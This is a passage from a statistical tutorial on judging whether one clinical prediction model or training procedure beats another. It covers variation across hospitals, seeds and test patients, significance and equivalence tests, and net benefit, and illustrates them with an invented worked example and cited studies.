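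Vangala and colleagues also found a problem that random splits cannot detect. They trained a model using only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images, but 0.496 on the official test images, no better than guessing. The files of healthy and sick children evidently differed in some way unrelated to their lungs, and the difference did not carry over to the test images. Every random split of the training images would have left this difference in both parts.

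### From one hospital to another

A new hospital can differ in many ways at once, including its patients, its equipment and how its doctors record a diagnosis. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, measured how much such differences affect the AUC. They collected 1,603 external validations (tests of an existing model on a new population) of 469 cardiovascular disease models.

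AUCs vary between validations partly by chance, because each study has a limited number of patients. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore assumed that each observed AUC equals a true AUC for that setting plus sampling error, and that a model's true AUCs vary around that model's mean. The SD of those true AUCs, which they call τ (tau), averaged 0.055 across the 469 models.

Their example is CRUSADE, a risk model for patients with angina. In its first external validation, it had an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87). After nine validations, the pooled AUC was 0.69 (interval 0.63 to 0.76), and the two intervals do not overlap. The estimate of τ was 0.09, and the 95% prediction interval for the true AUC in a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89.

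More validations do not remove this uncertainty. EuroSCORE, a model for heart surgery patients, has 83 validations, so its mean AUC is known very precisely, but the AUC at the next hospital could still be well above or below that mean. If τ is 0.05, the prediction interval extends at least 0.1 on each side of the mean, however many validations there are.

Most models have far fewer validations. Just over half of the 469 had only one, which gives no information about τ. With only a few validations, the standard methods often estimate τ as zero, because sampling error could explain all the observed variation. The journal version, *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), warns that these methods grossly underestimate the uncertainty when there are fewer than five validations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest using the distribution of τ across all 469 models as a starting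 point for estimating τ for each new model.

If τ were 0.055 for procedure A, the difference between its measured AUC at the group's hospital and its true AUC at another hospital would have an SD of √(0.055² + 0.055² + 0.025²), or about 0.08. The formula includes 0.055 once for each hospital and 0.025 for the group's limited number of test patients. The registry covers models published up to 2015, so τ may be different for newer neural networks.

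The τ of 0.055 describes how a single model's AUC varies across hospitals, not how the difference between two models varies. If a hospital's patients are unusually similar to one another, they are harder to rank, and the AUCs of A and B will both be lower there. The earlier formula for paired differences applies, with τ in place of the standard error and r as the correlation between the true AUCs of A and B across hospitals. With a τ of 0.055, the difference would have an SD of 0.025 if r is 0.9, and 0.008 if r is 0.99. The van Leeuwen data do not include r, because each validation tested a single model.

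Studies that compare two models in several cohorts provide some evidence. *Use of Repeated Blood Pressure and Cholesterol Measurements* pooled cohorts to test whether repeated measurements predict cardiovascular disease better than single ones. Averaging each person's repeated measurements raised the C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur at different times, by 0.0040 (95% interval 0.0023 to 0.0057). A more complex statistical summary raised it by 0.0023.

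The study measures variation between cohorts with I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error cannot explain. I² was 99% for every model's C-index, but 67% and 74% for the two gains. This means the real variance between cohorts was 99 times the sampling variance for the C-index, but only two to three times for the gains, whose sampling variance is itself smaller because they are paired differences. Pairing therefore removed most of the variation between cohorts, though the gains still differed by more than chance would explain.

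Pairing doesn't always work so well. *Reassessing of the incremental predictive value of triglyceride-glucose index* pooled studies that added a single blood marker to existing risk models. I² for the gain in C-index was 99.1%, mainly because one large cohort gave a result in the opposite direction. Without that cohort, the pooled gain was 0.0051 (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0094). The study rates its evidence as very low certainty, but it shows that a new predictor can help in one population and not in another. B's gain of 0.006 at one hospital could likewise disappear or reverse at another.

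### Seeds that match on the usual test and differ elsewhere

Runs that looked equivalent can also perform differently at a new hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that many different sets of weights can perform equally well on patients like those in the training set. The seed then determines which set the procedure returns. They call this "underspecification" and looked for it in three medical applications.

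The first application was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its ten training runs differed only in the starting weights used in the last stage of training. The AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007).

This comparison is less conclusive than the p-value suggests. The new camera's test set had 287 photographs and the standard one had 3,712. If chance variation on individual photographs caused all the differences between runs, the SD would be about √(3,712/287), or 3.6, times as large on the smaller set. The test allows for uncertainty in the two SDs, but it does not appear to correct for this expected difference.

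The predicted risks are clearer evidence. D'Amour and colleagues show two of the ten networks whose predicted risks matched the observed frequencies almost equally well on each of the four familiar cameras. The two networks' risks differed markedly on the new camera.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to classify skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied more between networks for some types than for others. To check whether this was because those types had fewer images, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and recalculated the spread. Of the four types they report, only type IV varied more than shuffling would usually produce (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and they call the analysis exploratory.

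The remaining application was predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors diagnose this condition from blood creatinine levels. Most patients have their creatinine tested in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may also have it tested at other times. A model could therefore learn from the timing of tests as well as their results, and timing depends on each hospital's routines.

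D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network types. The models scored similarly on the ordinary test, but D'Amour and colleagues conclude that those scores don't show how much a model relies on such routines. Some of the differences between the models may come from the network type rather than the seed.

The medical evidence is weaker than the general argument, but it agrees with Jordan's finding that fully trained networks differ more on unfamiliar images. The research group could check this by scoring its own ten models on patients from a second hospital. To compare the SDs fairly, it would need to match the two hospitals' samples on the number of deaths and the number of survivors, because a smaller sample could by itself make the runs look more different.

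## Deciding whether one training procedure beats another

Most papers that prefer procedure B to procedure A rely on the same argument, although few write it out:

1. B's mean AUC is higher than A's.
2. The gap is large compared with the spread between training runs.
3. The spread between runs is the uncertainty that matters.
4. Therefore B is the better procedure.

In the worked example, B had a higher mean AUC than A in these runs (0.853 versus 0.847). This gain is weaker evidence that B is the better procedure if the group spent more effort tuning B, and no test on the AUCs can detect that. The other two premises take more work to establish.

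### Is the gap large compared with the spread?

Overlapping SD bars, which many readers check for, do not show that two procedures are equal, because extra runs make the means more precise without shrinking the SDs. Here, A's bar (0.8425 to 0.8515) overlaps B's (0.8492 to 0.8568). With thirty runs of each procedure and the same SDs, the bars would overlap just as much, but the group would know each mean to within about 0.002.

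Even when two procedures' error bars don't overlap, the difference between them may not be statistically significant. If each procedure has three runs and the bars, drawn one standard deviation either side of the mean, just touch, a t-test gives a p-value of 0.07.

Welch's t-test is a better way to compare the gap with the spread. It divides the difference in means by its standard error and does not assume that the two SDs are equal:

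t = (mean of B − mean of A) / √(SD_A²/n + SD_B²/n)

For five runs of each procedure, the standard error is √(0.0000200/5 + 0.0000145/5), or 0.0026, and t is 0.006/0.0026, or 2.28. With about 7.8 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.053. If five more runs of each procedure left the means and SDs unchanged, t would rise to 3.23 and the p-value would fall to about 0.005.

So the gap is fairly large compared with the spread, and more runs could make the result look very convincing.

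### Is the spread between runs the uncertainty that matters?

The p-value of 0.005 would come from the same 1,000 test patients and 100 deaths as the p-value of 0.053. Welch's test on the runs assesses whether B would keep its lead on these patients if the group repeated both training procedures with new seeds, but it cannot show whether that lead would hold for other patients.

The standard error of the difference between the two means is 0.0097 when it includes variation from the test patients (see the section on test patients). This gives a 95% interval for the gain of −0.013 to 0.025 and a p-value of 0.53.

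The table shows what would happen with more runs if the means and SDs stayed the same. The last column shows how often Welch's test on the runs would find a significant difference if A and B were equally good in the whole population. Such differences would arise because the test patients happened to suit one procedure better.

| Runs of each procedure | p-value from the runs alone | 95% interval including test patients | False positives from the test on runs |
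|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.013 to 0.025 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.005 | −0.013 to 0.025 | 69% |
| 30 | Below 0.00001 | −0.012 to 0.024 | 82% |

A test at the 5% level should give 5% in the last column. Extra runs push the figure further above 5%, because they measure one procedure's chance advantage on these 1,000 patients more precisely.

The premise that the spread between runs is the relevant uncertainty is therefore false here, and the conclusion does not follow.

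### Tests on runs in published papers

In *Assessing the Clinical Utility of Expanded Macular OCTs Using Machine Learning*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise three eye diseases from retinal scans, using between one and 61 slices of each scan. They ran each model with ten seeds and compared it with the one-slice model using a one-sided rank-sum test, which tests whether one group of AUCs tends to rank above another. They multiplied each p-value by 180 to allow for the number of comparisons.

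Every model with at least five slices was significantly better for all three diseases. For glaucoma, the AUC rose from 0.889 with one slice to 0.921 with 61. This gain of 0.032 may well be real, but the p-values reflect only variation between seeds on one held-out set of about a fifth of the 2,371 patients.

The models were tested on slightly different patients because Lin and colleagues dropped visits from the data if they lacked the slices a model needed. The 61-slice model therefore had fewer visits than the one-slice model. Part of the gain could come from which visits remained, and repeating the training with more seeds would not reveal this.

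#### Pairing runs by seed number

A paired test analyses the differences between matched runs. This helps when matched runs share some random variation, for example because both procedures used the same random split for training and testing. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend reusing each split and seed for both procedures.

A shared seed number is often the only thing that two runs have in common. Seed 42 does not give two differently built networks the same starting weights, and gradient boosting has no starting weights at all. The matching is then arbitrary, and with few runs the result depends heavily on it. The worked example shows by how much:

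| How the group matches A's runs with B's | Differences in AUC | p-value, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest with lowest, highest with highest | 0.007, 0.006, 0.006, 0.006, 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Lowest with highest, highest with lowest | 0.017, 0.010, 0.006, 0.002, −0.005 | 0.18 |

Both rows use the same ten AUCs and have the same mean difference.

If the group pairs runs arbitrarily but fixes the pairs in advance, a paired test is still valid for the runs, but it is weaker than Welch's test. Five pairs give four degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 2.78, compared with about 2.32 for Welch's test. Bouthillier and colleagues write that pairing runs with different starting weights would not hurt, which is nearly true for the 29 runs they recommend but less so for five.

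In *Using deep learning to monitor children’s nutritional status for child stunting identification*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a paired t-test over five seeds to compare a neural network for identifying stunting (being very short for one's age) with six other methods, including logistic regression and gradient boosting. On data from a US survey, their network had an AUC of 0.961 ± 0.003, and the best of the other methods, also a neural network, had 0.950 ± 0.004.

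The seeds probably did not change the data split, because drawing a new test set of 396 children for each seed would by itself produce an SD of about 0.011, several times the reported values. The matched runs therefore probably shared no source of random variation beyond the test set, which was the same for all runs, so pairing them is probably not justified.

Luo and colleagues do not report their p-values, but Welch's test on their published means and SDs gives a p-value below 0.002. About 166 of the 396 children in the test set had stunting. With these numbers, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.011 for a single AUC, which is as large as the gain. If the two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be about two standard errors of the difference, just enough for significance, but with a correlation of 0.8 it would be only 1.5.

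The network's AUC was also 0.010 or 0.011 higher than the runner-up's on three other child-health surveys. Getting the same result on different children is stronger evidence than any p-value computed across training seeds.

A different problem affects all four surveys, because Luo and colleagues defined stunting by a child's height, age and sex, using the World Health Organization growth standards, and gave the models the same three variables as inputs. Looking up each child in the standards would identify every case without any training. The comparison therefore shows which method best approximates a known formula, which may have little to do with which would best predict an unknown outcome.

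#### Tests that cannot reach significance

Some researchers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because it does not assume that the paired differences follow a bell-shaped distribution. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. If neither procedure is better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so n pairs have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme result is that all the signs agree, which happens in two of these patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

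| Pairs of runs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

With five seeds, the test can never be significant at the 5% level, even if B beats A by a wide margin every time. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore no evidence about whether B is better than A.

Alajmi, Elnahal and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake in *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies*. They compared five ways of preparing retinal photographs, with three seeds each, and left the test out, noting that three seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.05. They reported means and SDs and described the rankings as indicative.

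The rank-sum test that Lin and colleagues used doesn't pair the runs, and it can reach smaller p-values than a paired rank test can with the same number of runs. Its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.008 with five runs of each procedure and 0.10 with three. In the worked example, it gives a p-value of 0.06, close to that of Welch's t-test.

#### Counting nested runs as independent

Some groups repeat their runs at two levels, for example by drawing several data splits and training with several seeds on each. Runs on the same split are not independent, because a split that happens to be easy or hard affects all of them.

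In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a study outside medicine, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give a good example of how to calculate confidence intervals from repeated training runs. They trained small networks to audit other AI models, for instance by detecting lies. Each setting had 64 runs, from eight outer seeds, which changed the data, and eight inner seeds, which changed only the network's starting weights and dropout. They calculated confidence intervals across the eight outer seeds.

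If V_outer and V_inner are the two variance components, the variance of the mean over all 64 runs is V_outer/8 + V_inner/64. Treating the runs as independent would give (V_outer + V_inner)/64, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of up to √8, about 2.8, when most of the variance comes from the data. Similarly, a medical study with five splits and ten seeds per split has five units to analyse instead of fifty, and even those five are not fully independent if their patients overlap.

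### How cross-validation settings change the verdict

In cross-validation, the researcher chooses how many parts (folds) to divide the data into and how often to repeat the whole process. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues tested how much these choices affect a comparison between models.

The researchers needed two classifiers with no built-in difference in quality. In each round, they trained a logistic regression and made two altered copies, adding a random set of numbers to the weights of one and subtracting the same numbers from the weights of the other. They then compared the two copies' accuracies across all rounds. They used three sets of brain scans: people with and without Alzheimer's disease, people with and without autism, and boys and girls. They ran the experiment 100 times for each combination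 of folds and repetitions.

An ordinary paired t-test gave significant differences more often as the number of folds and repetitions grew. On the scans of boys and girls, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. A corrected t-test, which allows for the overlap between rounds, gave fewer significant differences, but its results still depended on these settings.

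These significant results are not all false positives. Each experiment used the same random numbers in every round, so one copy may really have been slightly more accurate than the other. But repeating a cross-validation adds no new patients, so an increase of 49 points is hard to justify.

Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five real methods, such as random forests and logistic regression, in all ten possible pairs. They analyzed each pair 100 times, using four statistical tests under each of 25 cross-validation settings. On the scans of boys and girls, no pair differed significantly in all 100 analyses, but at least nine of the ten did in some. A researcher who tried several settings could therefore usually find one that gave the desired answer.

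The results of DeLong's test and McNemar's test depended less on the number of folds. McNemar's test compares the number of patients that only the first model classifies correctly with the number that only the second does. Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend using one of these tests consistently, which would make studies easier to compare but would not make the p-values correct. Zeng and colleagues found that DeLong's test on cross-validated predictions gave 21% false positives on one dataset (see the section on test patients).

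### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues propose replacing the difference in means with the probability that one procedure beats the other in a single comparison. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both procedures many times, changing the data split and as many other sources of variation as possible each time, and pair the runs that share a split.
2. Calculate the share of pairs in which B wins.
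3. Resample the pairs with replacement to obtain a 95% interval for this share.
4. Call B better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The lower limit guards against chance, and the upper limit is meant to exclude gains too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it separated published improvements from noise on their five tasks. With a 5% risk of missing the difference, a group needs 29 runs of each procedure to detect a probability of 0.75 and 181 to detect a probability of 0.6.

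They compared this rule with two common ones in simulations based on their five tasks. Under both common rules, a procedure wins if its gain exceeds a fixed threshold. They set this threshold at the size of a typical published improvement.

| Rule | False positives when the procedures are equal | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare the means of 50 runs | Below 5% | About 90% |
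| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The last two rows differ mostly because of the threshold, which was about two SDs of a single run. If the AUCs are normally distributed with equal SDs, a procedure that wins 75% of the time has a mean AUC only 0.95 SDs higher, so a rule that requires a difference of two SDs will nearly always miss it. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the main problem and that a t-test would adjust it to the variance and the number of runs. The simulations therefore do not show that their rule is better than a t-test.

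The requirement for the upper limit is also lenient. An interval from 0.52 to 0.78 would pass, although most of it lies below 0.75.

In the worked example, B wins 21 of the 25 possible pairings and ties one. Counting the tie as half a win gives a probability of 0.86 that B wins. But all ten models were tested on the same patients, so this figure, like Welch's test on the runs, ignores how much the result would vary with different test patients. If B's true gain is 0.006 and each comparison uses new test patients as well as new seeds, the SD of the difference is 0.011 and B would win about 71% of the time.

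The probability also depends on the size of the test set. If we again assume that luck explains the spread between runs, the same gain of 0.006 would make B win more than 99% of the time with 26,000 patients in each comparison. A threshold of 0.75 measures how large a gain is relative to the noise, not how much it would matter to patients.

Bouthillier and colleagues say their method does not apply to finished models, such as those a hospital buys or contestants submit to a competition. Nobody retrains these models, so only the test patients can vary.

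### Adding a term for the seed

Sanchez and colleagues start with the error from the test patients and add the variation between seeds:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

This is their formula for segmentation, where each of the n patients has a score. The two models' scores have SDs s_A and s_B and correlation r. They set the SDs between seeds, δ_A and δ_B, at 0.01. For classification, they add the same amount of random variation to each model's accuracy.

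A larger test set shrinks only the first part. With unlimited patients, the standard error is still √2 × 0.01, or 0.014. A lead of 0.01 is then 0.71 standard errors, and the probability that the runner-up is really as good or better is 24%. The winner would still be the better method about three times out of four, but 24% is far above the 5% that Sanchez and colleagues accept, which explains why they find gains of 0.01 doubtful at any test-set size.

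A hospital choosing between two finished models does not need the seed term in its calculation, but a researcher comparing two training procedures does. If the researcher has run each procedure only once, the full term applies. With five runs of each, the variance from the seeds is one-fifth as large, and the probability of a false claim falls from 24% to 6%.

The value of 0.01 is also uncertain, because it probably includes some of the luck that the first part of the equation already covers. Sanchez and colleagues list 16 to 188 cases for the test sets used to get this value. Some of their SDs match those that Bosma and colleagues measured on 361 and 602 patients, so the test sets may be larger than listed. Even with 300 patients and an error rate of 10%, Jordan's formula gives an SD of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy from luck alone.

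The table shows how the result changes if only part of the variance between seeds is real. The 60% comes from the rough estimate for Bosma and colleagues' cancer-detection ensembles, and the 10% from the estimate for Zech and colleagues' chest X-ray networks on 792 images.

| Share of the seed variance that is real | Real SD between seeds | Probability of a false claim, one run each | Probability of a false claim, five runs each |
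|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 24% | 6% |
| 60% | 0.008 | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.003 | 1% | Below 0.1% |

All the probabilities are for a lead of 0.01 on an unlimited test set. A lead of 0.01 from single runs remains doubtful if most of the variance is real. A large test set and several runs can support it in every row except the top one, which narrowly misses the 5% limit.

### Testing for equivalence

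Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two training procedures are practically equal. A non-significant difference does not show that they are equally good, because almost no difference will be significant in a small study.

To show that training procedures A and B are equivalent, analysts first fix an equivalence margin, the largest difference in average AUC they consider unimportant. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference and call the procedures equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests, one to rule out that B is better than A by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is worse by more than that. A 90% interval corresponds to running each test at the 5% level, and a 95% interval to the 2.5% level.

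With a margin of ±0.01, the research group cannot call A and B equivalent, because its interval of −0.013 to 0.025 extends beyond the margin on both sides. It cannot call them different either, because the interval includes zero. Even if the observed gain had been zero, the group would have needed about 3,600 test patients to establish equivalence. With the observed gain of 0.006, it would have needed about 23,000.

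An equivalence test is also unreliable if its interval reflects only the variation between runs. With thirty runs of each procedure, that interval would be 0.004 to 0.008. The group could then report that A and B differ significantly and that they are equivalent within ±0.01, although the data from its 1,000 patients support neither claim.

### Equivalence in the intensive-care study

Uddin and colleagues used an equivalence test to compare two versions of their network for predicting death in intensive care. The network represents each patient's stay as a central point linked to one point for each vital sign and laboratory test. One version has separate weights for each type of link, with 223,121 parameters in total, and the other uses the same weights for every type, with 62,481.

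They trained each version with five seeds and used the patient bootstrap that keeps all runs together, with 2,000 samples. They calculated the interval from the average of the five differences in AUC, which is the same however the runs are matched.

They also compared the version with separate weights with logistic regression and gradient boosting. The results illustrate the possible outcomes of an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.01:

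| Comparator and test patients | Difference in AUC (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, home hospital, 2020–2022 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.002) | Equivalent |
| Shared weights, 205 other hospitals | 0.003 (0.001 to 0.005) | Different, but by less than the margin |
| Gradient boosting, home hospital, 2020–2022 | −0.007 (−0.011 to −0.003) | Different, possibly by more than the margin |
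| Logistic regression, home hospital, 2008–2016 | 0.009 (−0.001 to 0.020) | Undecided |
| Logistic regression, 205 other hospitals | 0.080 (0.074 to 0.086) | Different by more than the margin |

A note in the paper reports the difference as −0.003, but the version with separate weights had the higher mean AUC (0.809 versus 0.805).

The two versions differed by less than 0.005 on all four test sets, and all four intervals lay inside the margin, so Uddin and colleagues conclude that the versions are equivalent. They chose the margin after the analysis, so they could have picked one that gave this answer. The late choice made little difference here, because none of the intervals extends beyond 0.005 in either direction and any margin larger than that would have led to the same conclusion.

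A more serious limitation, which Uddin and colleagues state, is that the intervals treat the ten trained models as fixed. At the other hospitals, the SD between seeds was 0.009 for one version and 0.010 for the other. There were 6,512 deaths among their patients, so chance variation in the patient sample can explain only a small part of that spread.

At other hospitals, if the two sets of runs vary independently, the standard error of the difference is 0.007 from the seeds alone, compared with 0.001 from the patients. The combined interval is about −0.013 to 0.019, which crosses the margin on both sides. The study therefore shows that these two sets of five trained models perform equally well on average at other hospitals, but not that new runs of the two versions would. At the home hospital, the SDs were 0.001 to 0.005, and the intervals stay inside the margin even when they include variation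 between seeds.

With 54,696 test patients and only five seeds, nearly all the uncertainty here comes from the seeds, whereas in the worked example it comes from the test patients.

#### A benefit that disappeared

An earlier version of the study concluded that separate weights improved the AUC. When Uddin and colleagues retested the older design, separate weights again gave a higher AUC, by 0.009, 0.007 and 0.005 on the three home-hospital test sets.

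The older design did not label each point with the measurement it represented, so the network had to infer from the values whether a point was a heart rate or an oxygen level. When Uddin and colleagues added these labels and rescaled each measurement separately, the AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.06 at the home hospital and by 0.11 at the other hospitals, and separate weights no longer gave an advantage. They suggest that separate weights had partly made up for the missing labels by letting the network distinguish vital signs from laboratory tests, but they have not proved this.

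The earlier advantage of separate weights may have been real for the older design. If so, more seeds and more patients would have confirmed it without exposing the mistake, which was to assume that separate weights help in general.

The earlier version also used a weak comparator, a logistic regression that pooled statistics from different measurements and had an AUC of 0.769. A properly built logistic regression reached 0.887 to 0.888 on the later patients from the home hospital. A new method's mean AUC can therefore be higher simply because the old method was poorly implemented.

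#### A leak that every run shared

The earlier network also received each patient's total length of stay in intensive care, and longer stays were associated with death. This input leaked information from the future, because the total stay is not known 48 hours after admission, when the model is supposed to make its prediction.

Removing the leak lowered the AUC from 0.853 to 0.834 for the version with separate weights and from 0.840 to 0.820 for the shared version. Uddin and colleagues changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time, so they cannot attribute the whole drop of about 0.02 to the leak.

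After the correction, the SDs between seeds were 0.004 and 0.008, so the drop was several times the spread for one version and more than twice for the other. But the leak was present in every run and for every test patient, so it raised all the AUCs together, and neither the spread between runs nor a bootstrap of the patients could have revealed it. Uddin and colleagues found it by checking what each input contained and when it became available.

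### Matching the test to the claim

Before running any test, the research group should check that every input was available at the time of prediction and that both procedures received the same tuning effort. It should then write down the exact claim it wants to make, because each claim needs a different interval.

| Claim | How to test it | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| This trained model of B's ranks patients better than that one of A's | DeLong's test or a paired bootstrap of the test patients, with no term for the seed | For a gap of 0.006, −0.016 to 0.028: undecided |
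| B is better on average when trained on these patients | Bootstrap the test patients, keep all runs together, and add any real variation between runs | −0.013 to 0.025: undecided |
| B is better on average with other training patients too | Retrain both procedures on many resampled training sets, count each set as one observation, and include the error from the test patients | −0.023 to 0.035, using the assumed SD of 0.008 between training sets: undecided |
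| A and B are practically equal | Fix a margin in advance and check that the whole interval for the relevant claim lies inside it | Not shown for a margin of ±0.01 |
| B is better at other hospitals | Calculate the paired difference at each of several hospitals and include the variation between hospitals | No data |

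## Whether a real gain in AUC matters to patients

Suppose a much larger study establishes that B's true AUC is 0.006 higher than A's. A hospital would still need to know what its patients would gain from using B. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it is calculated from pairs of patients, while doctors make decisions about one patient at a time.

### Pairs, thresholds and calibration

An increase of 0.01 in AUC means that the model puts one more pair of patients in every hundred in the right order, but the share of patients who get the right treatment may not rise by the same amount.

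In the worked example, a single patient could account for B's whole gain of 540 pairs. Suppose doctors act on predicted risks of 10% or more, and 600 of the 900 survivors are below that level. If one patient who died moves from the bottom of the ranking to just above 540 survivors, the AUC rises by 0.006. That patient's predicted risk is still below 10%, so the doctors do nothing differently.

Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, points out that separating a patient at 1.0% risk from one at 1.1% can raise the AUC as much as separating a patient at 5% from one at 20%, if the differences in rank are the same. Only the second distinction is likely to affect treatment.

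The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) shows that it is a weighted average of the sensitivity at every possible threshold, with most weight on the thresholds where patients without the outcome are concentrated. Real decisions involve a much narrower range of thresholds. In prostate cancer screening, for example, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes it as unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a biopsy.

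Decisions also depend on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, which the AUC does not measure. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, so the AUCs alone could not show which model was better for patients.

### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the value of a model's decisions at a stated threshold. For n patients and a threshold t:

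net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the odds of the threshold. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and so treats the harm of a false positive as one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

The threshold depends on what the intervention does. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug does more good than harm only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

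For the worked example, suppose that the two models give these results at a threshold of 10%. The counts are invented, like the AUCs.

| Per 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths foreseen (true positives) | 80 | 81 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 300 | 290 |
| Net benefit | 0.080 − 0.300/9 = 0.0467 | 0.081 − 0.290/9 = 0.0488 |

The AUC gain of 0.0021 is equivalent to predicting about two more deaths per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms, or to avoiding 19 false alarms without missing any more deaths.

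A model also has to beat the two strategies that need no model, acting on everyone and acting on no one. Both have a net benefit of zero here, so using A instead of no model adds 0.0467 to net benefit, about 22 times as much as replacing A with B.

These invented counts are fairly favorable to B. If the scores of both groups follow bell-shaped curves of equal width and the predicted risks are accurate, a rise in AUC from 0.847 to 0.853 increases net benefit by only 0.0011 at this threshold. The gain in the example is larger because B happens to improve on A near the 10% threshold.

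Poor calibration could easily cancel either gain. Under the same assumptions, a model with an AUC of 0.853 has a net benefit of 0.054. If it predicted half the real risk for every patient, doctors using the 10% threshold would act only on patients whose real risk was above 20%. The net benefit would fall to 0.048, a loss three times as large as B's invented gain.

#### Equal AUCs, different decisions

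Two ROC curves that cross can have the same area. For example, two hypothetical tests, P and Q, give only a positive or negative result. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 100 die, P correctly predicts 60 deaths with 90 false alarms, and Q correctly predicts 90 deaths with 360 false alarms. Both tests have an AUC of 0.75.

| Threshold | Net benefit of P | Net benefit of Q | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
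| 5% | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.038 | 0.000 | −0.125 |

Q is better when the intervention is safe enough to use at a 5% risk. At 20%, P is clearly better and Q is no more useful than doing nothing.

A high AUC does not guarantee a large benefit either. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women and found an AUC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without it, for a net benefit of 0.443.

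Nearly half of these women had cancer, so giving all of them advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The model's net benefit was 0.014 higher, which is equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing a cancer. Surgeons might value that highly, but they couldn't have calculated it from the AUC.

#### From foreseen deaths to prevented deaths

Predicting a death helps the patient only if someone can act on the prediction. Suppose the hospital gives every flagged patient a drug that prevents 10% of deaths and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. With A, the drug would prevent 8.0 deaths per 1,000 patients and cause 3.8 side effects. With B, it would prevent 8.1 deaths and cause 3.7 side effects. Switching to B would prevent about one death or serious side effect per 5,300 patients.

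That is about one event a year for a hospital with 5,000 such patients a year, and about 190 for a health system with a million. If no treatment changes the outcome, B's advantage has no value at any scale, except perhaps for planning or conversations with families.

B flags 371 patients per 1,000 and A flags 380, so switching to B would hardly change the number of cases staff have to review. If B requires a blood test that A does not, the cost and discomfort of testing all 1,000 patients could easily exceed the benefit. If B uses the same hospital records as A, the main costs are installing, checking and maintaining it.

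A model can also harm patients because of how doctors respond to it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that models with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still make patients' outcomes worse, which they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, more of those patients will do badly and the predictions will look accurate. A hospital could not detect this from the AUC or net benefit calculated on old records, so it would have to study what happens when doctors use the model.

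### Is the AUC too insensitive?

Some researchers think a model can improve in useful ways while its AUC barely changes. Cook used data from 26,901 women in the Women's Health Study, who were followed for about ten years for heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model with age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.78. Dropping blood pressure or smoking from the full model lowered it only to 0.76. Anyone who required a large gain in AUC from each new predictor would have rejected most of the established risk factors.

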